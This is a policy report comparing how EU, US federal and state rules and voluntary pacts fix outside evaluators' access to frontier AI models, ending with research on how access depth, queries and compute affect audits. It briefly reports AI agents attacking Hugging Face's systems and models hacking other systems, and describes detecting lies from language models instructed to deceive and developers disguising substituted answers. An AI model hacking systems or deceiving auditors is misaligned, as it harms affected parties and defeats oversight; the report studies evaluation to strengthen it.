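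The Commission also picks the experts. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically disqualify the expert. The rule could still count against some of the most experienced organisations, since METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have current agreements with OpenAI. A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

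The regulation gives evaluators weaker publication rights than some contracts do. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation neither entitles them to publish their findings nor requires the Commission to publish them. However, once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer no longer makes the final decision on what is confidential. The Commission can require it to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document. If the Commission rejects a claim, the developer has a week to object, after which the Commission can order disclosure in a decision that gives its reasons.

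The access terms under Article 92 of the EU AI Act are regulator-set because the Commission writes them and the developer has no right to bargain over them. But the Commission writes them for one evaluation at a time, so developers cannot know in advance what it will ask for. Article 92 gives a right of access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so an independent group such as METR has none unless the Commission appoints it.

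### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

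The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler represents developers in such matters and is probably closer to the events. One set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

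In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission has therefore used its power to ask about outside testing, but it remains unknown whether it can obtain weights or employee-level access from an unwilling developer.

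### When the Code of Practice calls for an outside evaluator

The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code of Practice is adequate for showing compliance with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A developer that does not sign the code still has to meet the Act's obligations by other means. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) contains the rules on evaluators.

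Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model with systemic risk. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as part of this assessment, in addition to the developer's own staff. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, adequate information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets.

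The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on a particular risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A new flagship model will seldom qualify, since its maker usually advertises it as more capable than the last one. The exception is more useful for smaller or cheaper models. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Comparisons may therefore start from a model that no outsider ever tested.

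The second exception applies when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter because few organisations do this work. It also leaves the developer to judge whether the applicants were qualified.

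In either case, a developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report, the account of a model's risks that goes to the AI Office. If it used one, it must explain its choice and describe the access, time and other resources it provided. It can instead have the evaluator send that description directly to the AI Office. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, whereas the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office can therefore compare the terms different developers offer, but evaluators preparing to negotiate cannot.

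### Which terms the Code fixes

The Code has separate provisions for evaluations in the risk assessment before release and for research on models already on the market. The table compares the two.

| Term | Evaluation before release | Research after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | As appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable public version, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
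| Internal signals | As appropriate, activations, gradients, token probabilities and chains of thought | Chains of thought, if available |
| Information | As appropriate, the model specification, relevant training data, test sets and past results | Not specified |
| Time | Enough for the risk and method; at least 20 business days suits most | Not specified |
| Computing resources | An adequate budget, including for long and repeated runs | Free access, in an amount not specified |
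| Use of evaluators' data | The developer may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without permission | The developer may use results only to assess and reduce risk, and may not train on test data without permission |
| Publication | Left to the contract | The developer may delay or block it for at most 30 business days, save in exceptional cases |

The firmest rules cover evaluators' data and, after release, model versions and publication. Before release, the Code leaves most terms of access to the developer and evaluator. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but do not list what a developer must provide. An evaluator that wanted activations would have to persuade the developer that its test needed them.

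The Code also gives the 20-day figure only as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults, running the tests and analysing the results. Outside evaluators reportedly had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of that time. But an evaluator given one week could not prove a breach from the figure alone, because the developer could say its case was an exception. The figure is most useful as an opening position in a negotiation and as a benchmark for the AI Office.

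Evaluators have much stronger publication rights once a model is on the market. Signatories must then give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access, publish the criteria for choosing them, and refrain from legal or technical retaliation over their tests and findings. Evaluators are protected from retaliation only if they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use findings as threats, and if they follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless disclosure would, for example, materially increase the risk.

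No similar limit applies to evaluations before release. The Model Report must include outside evaluators' reports only so far as existing confidentiality duties allow. METR's contract for GPT-5.6 Sol required OpenAI's approval of the report. A contract like this therefore does not seem to conflict with these provisions, even though findings from before release are the ones that could still affect it.

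The AI Office has not settled the terms for embedded evaluations either, although the European Commission can already demand employee-level access for itself. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on what access embedded evaluators should have, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay their reports.

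### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed American proposal, but it has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. Obernolte's office presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

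The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and create two kinds of outside check. The first would apply to "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. These developers would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether they had followed their own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result.

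The bill would entitle the auditor to timely access to all materials, records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer could, however, require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These conditions resemble those of OpenAI's summer pilot, which used escorts and company-owned devices. A developer could apply such conditions so strictly that the auditor saw everything but could take away little evidence for its report. The bill allows them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but does not require them to be narrow.

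The second check would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough, which is harder than judging whether the developer had followed it. It would report at least every six months and cover models in internal use as well as released ones.

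The licensed evaluator would have a stronger position than the annual auditor in several respects:

- The developer's security and confidentiality requirements would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and business information.
- The evaluator would have to describe any material limit on its scope, access or information in its report.
- The report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it before the regulator read it.
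- Federal or participating state officials could ask the department to review a redaction they considered too broad, and it would have 30 days to decide.

The risk of losing its licence, and so its business, would also give the evaluator a reason to press for access, even when a client wanted to limit it. The department would have to revoke the licence if the models the evaluator had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk reduction, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct.

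A developer that denied access could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. Developers could still dispute what access is "reasonably necessary". The bill does not specify a number of queries, an amount of computing or a right to the weights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write minimum requirements for the licensed evaluators' assessments, which could fill some of these gaps. Both checks would also follow a calendar schedule, so an evaluation need not take place before a model's release, although the department could order an extra one after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

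The bill should be clearer about whether the department may see an unredacted copy of the annual audit. One provision requires the developer to send the department a redacted copy, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication from which the developer has removed material. The second provision would presumably cover the audit report too, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

### California and New York

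California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe in it how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

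As enacted, California's law does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it gives evaluators no right to see a model. It affects access indirectly, because a developer that describes outside testing in its framework must follow the framework. This makes specific promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. The FRONTIER Act contains very similar disclosure duties and adds a compulsory audit.

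Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not set access terms for evaluators. The governor signed the Act in December 2025, and amendments brought it closer to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Developers can prepare for several of these regimes with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53. A developer that followed the EU Code everywhere would give evaluators more access than either state requires.

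### What the White House Accord leaves undefined

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies' promise to stop models from hacking other systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents.

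The Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The article also explains that the Accord doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for their work. The Accord has no terms on depth of access, time or publication. The outside auditor reports to the company's board committee, and the public has no right to see the report.

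The companies agreed to deadlines for their commitments at a White House meeting on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date.

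Auditors must be under contract a month before the companies have to settle the standards that an auditor would normally check against. The companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor that agrees its access terms in December will therefore have to guess what evidence it will need.

The auditor's task is also unclear. The Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls for an assessment of whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls mostly requires records, interviews and tests of the company's systems, while monitoring model safety could require continuing access to the models. Under the Accord, a company could meet the deadline by hiring either an accounting firm to review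 procedures or a group like METR to run months of experiments.

The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. For now, a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal sanction.

### No instrument fixes all the terms

None of these instruments fully sets access terms in advance, and none gives a number for queries, computing resources or staff interviews. An Article 92 decision could settle most of the terms, but only for a single evaluation by the Commission. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators an enforceable right to access but leave the extent of that access to later regulations and argument between the parties. In the table, "not set" means the instrument leaves the term to the developer or a contract.

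| Instrument | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | Depth of access | Time | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | The Commission | Set by decision; can include weights and employee-level access | Deadline for granting access set by decision | No duty to publish findings | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice, before release | Voluntary | Developer | "Adequate"; internals where appropriate | At least 20 business days suits most evaluations | Not set | None of its own; the AI Act still applies |
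| Code of Practice, after release | Voluntary | Developer, using published criteria | Public version and version with fewest safeguards | Not set | Delay of at most 30 business days, with exceptions | None of its own; the AI Act still applies |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | Developer | What is "reasonably necessary" | Yearly; length not set | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
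| FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluator | Bill | Developer, from licensed organisations | What is "reasonably necessary", unredacted | Report at least every six months | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; officials can contest redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Developer, if it uses one | Not set | Not set | Must disclose the extent of outside involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
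| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Developer, if it uses one | Not set | Not set | Published framework; no right for evaluators to publish | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Developer | Not set | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; length not set | Report to the board only | None |

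## Who favours which approach, and on what grounds?

Most people and companies that have taken a public position want some terms fixed and others negotiated. They disagree about which terms a developer should be free to negotiate and whether a law should enforce the rest. Several developers that negotiate their own contracts also support legislation, so their contracts don't reliably show which rules they would accept.

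### The researchers' letter of September 2026

More than 200 researchers have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), according to Reuters. The forum is an association of research organisations, and it published this open letter on 18 September, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and Transluce, all in a personal capacity. They set five conditions for embedded evaluations:

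1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers may not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
2. Each developer admits several evaluators with expertise in different risks, and encourages them to report where they disagree with each other or with its own staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction is limited in time, and only protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
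4. Developers do not retaliate against reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators can rely on keeping their funding after such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and premises as senior employees who do comparable risk work, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is exempt.

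OpenAI's November agreements fall short of several of these conditions, notably on contact with staff and on publication.

The letter supports fixed terms, but does not clearly support having a regulator set them. It addresses companies rather than legislators, and the signatories want such conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced" without specifying by whom. The conditions include no number of days, queries or tokens. Because they allow redaction to protect intellectual property, they would not by themselves have ended the October dispute over publication, which was largely about trade secrets.

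The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum is well placed to define independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funders and staff that the forum's members share with one another and with the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticises AEF-1, the voluntary standard that the letter cites as an example, because its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence evaluators. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report in the hope of a job and another invitation. A contractual right to publish would not remove that incentive, although the argument does not establish that any real evaluation was biased.

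### Developers' control over access

Rumman Chowdhury, a signatory and former US science envoy for AI, makes a similar point about the whole field. Without standards, she told Reuters, developers could control the access evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what evaluators report. Evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", she said, "whether explicitly or implicitly". The Hugging Face investigators' worry about deterring future invitations shows that developers can have this leverage without threatening anyone.

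Standard access terms would not remove this leverage while the developer still chose its evaluator, because the developer could decline to rehire an evaluator that had criticised it. Chowdhury's argument therefore supports rules on who selects and funds evaluators at least as strongly as it supports rules on access.

Other supporters of standards want evaluations that outsiders can compare. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both fulfil the White House Accord with assessments of very different rigour. Customers might also mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement, Desai adds. Desai runs an assurance firm that would probably gain business from formal standards, but the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

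Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each of its four assessors. Different terms may be reasonable, since a study of a training run and a review of test quality need different materials. The objection is stronger when the developer alone decides how the terms differ.

### The case for fitting terms to the evaluation

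One argument for negotiation is that technical rules go out of date. An article in the National Law Review warns that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay relevant longer. A writer for Lawfare complains that many state and federal bills treat AI as static, and that their definitions may not fit future models.

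Both writers are discussing AI regulation in general, and their point applies much more to some access terms than to others. A fixed token budget could become too small within a year, but a right to interview staff in private, or to publish after 30 days, depends very little on how models work.

Evaluations also need different kinds of access. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should fit the timing and depth of an assessment to the model, its use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. An evaluator repeating a developer's test may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. A reviewer of the developer's safety argument mostly needs documents and time. Reviews of test design are most useful while the developer can still change it. A single schedule for all three would give some evaluators access they don't need and others too little.

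ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements give assessors access "based on what each evaluation needs". The phrase does not specify who decides what an evaluation needs, and METR had asked for a broader scope than it got.

OpenAI also said that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized", according to text quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is a fair reason not to write the practices of a few pilot projects into law, but the researchers' letter had proposed a standard two months earlier. Without a standard, each developer's own protocols are also likely to become the model for the next contract.

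Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments in September, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI wanted the two sides to agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors to control their findings. But an OpenAI executive also endorsed the mandatory outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, so the principles do not amount to a general preference for negotiation.

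The US administration comes closer to rejecting regulator-set terms outright. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump has also argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). With the White House Accord, the administration maintained its view that AI companies are responsible for policing themselves, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. This position rests on concerns about slower American progress and competition with China, not on whether negotiated access leads to better evaluations.

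Congress may take a different view once Democrats take control of both houses in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but they say it is still unclear what form any action will take.

### Legal minimum terms with room above them

Dario Amodei of Anthropic now supports compulsory testing of powerful models by a qualified third party. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early legislation might have created pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government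 agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

In September Amodei added embedded evaluators to the plan. They would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic made this promise voluntarily, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants a law because he thinks a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

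Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He mainly means that states could pass stricter laws, and is not proposing a list of minimum access terms that evaluators could then improve on by negotiation. But a legal right to employee-like access would work as a minimum term. Unlike a list, it wouldn't need to be amended when employees get a new tool for studying a model, because the evaluator would get the tool too. Somebody would still have to decide which employee to use for the comparison.

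Some supporters of minimum rules start with a requirement that developers be audited. AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage, endorsed an Illinois bill that the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The National Law Review article outlines a broader version, in which regulators would set minimum standards for auditors' independence, testing methods, reporting and confidentiality, while companies and evaluators would work out many of the technical details.

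Evaluators have proposed their own minimum terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes assessments that try to verify or falsify a developer's particular safety claims. Apollo calls the principles a "minimal starting point" and hopes that developers and evaluators will adopt them voluntarily.

### Doubts about outside assessment under any terms

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Eastland adds that administration officials distrusted the likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many of its supporters fear that AI could cause human extinction and want to slow its development. Better access would not remove suspicion about the evaluators' motives, but publishing their methods and evidence would let sceptics check the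 results.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supports outside assessment but gives more careful grounds for doubting the science. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. There is also little agreement on which risks matter most. But evaluators with good access can catch some measurement errors, as METR did with GPT-5.4. Sacks's charge would be persuasive if large errors remained common even when evaluators had full access to the records.

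Some people who fear advanced AI are also sceptical of evaluations. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer concerned about extinction, argues that these regimes, the safety community's flagship project, have ended up helping AI companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. People who oppose building such models at all would probably have little interest in the terms for testing them.

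Miranda Bogen of CDT makes the narrower complaint that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz likewise supports compulsory testing but sees no enforcement behind it yet. Their criticism applies equally to fixed and negotiated terms, since either could produce an accurate report that nobody acts on. Amodei's proposal partly answers this criticism by giving the government power to block a model.

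### Do regulators know enough to write the terms?

Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most people capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Legislators who want mandatory audits are still learning what evaluators do, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Even Amodei, who wants regulation, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

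Regulators' limited information is a serious objection to detailed technical schedules, but it is a weaker argument for negotiation, because evaluators also negotiate without full information. The Hugging Face investigators did not know at first how many transcripts they were missing. A regulator can at least ask every developer the same question and compare the answers, which a single evaluator cannot do. Deciding which activations an evaluator should see requires an understanding of neural networks, but some terms, such as a deadline for redactions, require little technical knowledge to set.

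A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that a legal duty would attract expertise, because the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification that engineers, auditors and eventually insurers would enter. That seems plausible, since steady demand gives people a reason to build careers outside the developers. But many of the first recruits would presumably come from the developers, which would increase the conflicts of interest that worry Bak-Coleman.

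### Would developers capture the rule-making?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Hatheway raised this concern in May 2026 about a proposed White House working group of executives and officials, arguing that a review would not be independent if the companies under review helped design it. Bogen and her colleagues at CDT warn of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. They also note that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

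Developers are trying to influence the rules. OpenAI hopes its testing playbook will "help inform emerging standards", and the companies behind the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set best practices. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model.

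Lobbying does not prove capture, and developers know things that legislators need to learn. Negotiation also gives developers plenty of influence, usually in private and over one evaluator at a time. Opponents can attack a bill's public text before it becomes law, although Anthropic's draft became public only through a leak. But a captured rule would do more damage than a bad contract, because it would apply to every evaluator and could last for years. The danger is greatest if the rule also prevents evaluators or states from asking for more. The risk of capture is therefore a better argument against fixing all the terms than against setting minimum ones.

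### Can private contracts settle a public risk?

A developer and an evaluator can agree on terms that suit them both but leave out people the model could harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI agreed the seven questions with METR and Redwood Research, although the agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing incidents, but notes that outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened.

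Hatheway argues that a safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge is not a safety regime. The News International reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* that a group of 400 scientists from 34 countries reached a similar conclusion about voluntary commitments. They want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The EU's Henna Virkkunen replied that the AI Act is already sufficient for the risks from rogue AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign the scientists' call and attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures rather than existential risk.

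One argument for private agreements is that they can give evaluators access that no law requires. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily admitting credible evaluators. Some people believe that liability for damage gives companies enough reason to be careful, but Amodei disagrees and wants regulation as well. Relying on lawsuits has drawbacks because they usually come after the harm and the developer holds much of the evidence.

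A contract seems a legitimate way for a developer and an evaluator to settle matters that mainly affect the two of them, such as pay or on-site security procedures. It is harder to justify letting them decide what everyone else may learn about a danger to the public. A regulator's decision could be unfair, but people outside the contract could challenge it through courts and elections.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

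Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers could compare whether evaluators who need a developer's goodwill report similar problems more gently than regulator-appointed experts do. They could check how many of the Code of Practice's terms still suited the models of 2027. They could also examine whether audit costs drove smaller developers out of the market, and whether public bodies recruited and kept qualified staff.

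Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. People who agree on how much a mandatory evaluation slows a developer down may still disagree about whether the added safety is worth losing ground to China, which is partly a question of values. Whether an elected government or a company's management should have final authority over a risky model is also partly a question of values. If one paragraph of a report contains both a valuable trade secret and evidence of a dangerous flaw, the developer and the evaluator may agree on what it reveals and still disagree about whether the public should read it.

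## Which terms make a safety evaluation better, and what do they cost in security?

Evaluators tend to ask for deeper access to a model, and developers tend to resist on security grounds. Researchers have begun to measure how much deeper access improves an evaluation. The security risks are harder to measure, and the evidence is mostly expert judgement and a few reported incidents.

### Measuring access, queries and computing together

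Goyal and colleagues used a network, called the probe, as the auditor and varied three of its resources at once: depth of access (ℓ), number of queries (n) and computing capacity (p). At ℓ = 0, the auditor gets only the model's output. At ℓ = 1, it also gets a raw score or the token probabilities. Each further level adds one of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Computing capacity is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

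For every combination of ℓ, n and p, the researchers trained a probe and tested it on examples it had not seen. They did this 64 times per combination, using eight draws of the models or data and eight random starts for the probe, to separate real differences from luck. They applied the method to three audits:

| | Estimating unfairness | Catching substituted answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
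| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

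An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Unfairness and substituted answers

The fairness audit estimates how far a model's average prediction differs between two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with features x, and a is the person's group. During training, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for unequal predictions and penalised others, so that the gaps between groups varied widely. They trained each probe on 1,155 classifiers, then used it to estimate the gaps in 253 new ones.

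More queries and more computing reduced the average error most. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has the information it needs. In an audit like this one, a developer could keep the model's internals private with little effect on the result, provided it allowed plenty of queries.

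Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. The developer sometimes responded to a query about an input x by running the model on a different input, x̃, and reporting that result. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing an x̃ that closely resembled x but for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries it made and however large its probe, because a bare "yes" carries no trace of the input that produced it. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input and probably keeps details that later layers discard, which the auditor can compare with its query. Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.69, although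 that figure includes auditors with a single query per model. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, especially for auditors who could see the hidden layers.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a side experiment, the researchers chose the most similar input with the opposite prediction but did not match the confidence. The substituted answers then had scores close to zero, so an auditor who saw only the raw score caught nearly all of them. A regulator who planned only for careless cheating would therefore give auditors too little access to catch a more careful developer.

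The simulated developer always handed over the model's real internal values for the substituted input. A real developer might fabricate those values too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, because the values would have to be consistent across many layers, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

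The researchers used a public collection of transcripts for the lie-detection audit. Each language model had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the instruction. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

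Letting the auditor see one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the auditor could see no hidden layers, but only about 0.06 when it could see them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe. Each column to the right adds a level of access, and the number of transcripts is in brackets.

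| Model | Reply text (3,000) | Token probabilities (3,000) | One hidden layer (100) | One hidden layer (3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

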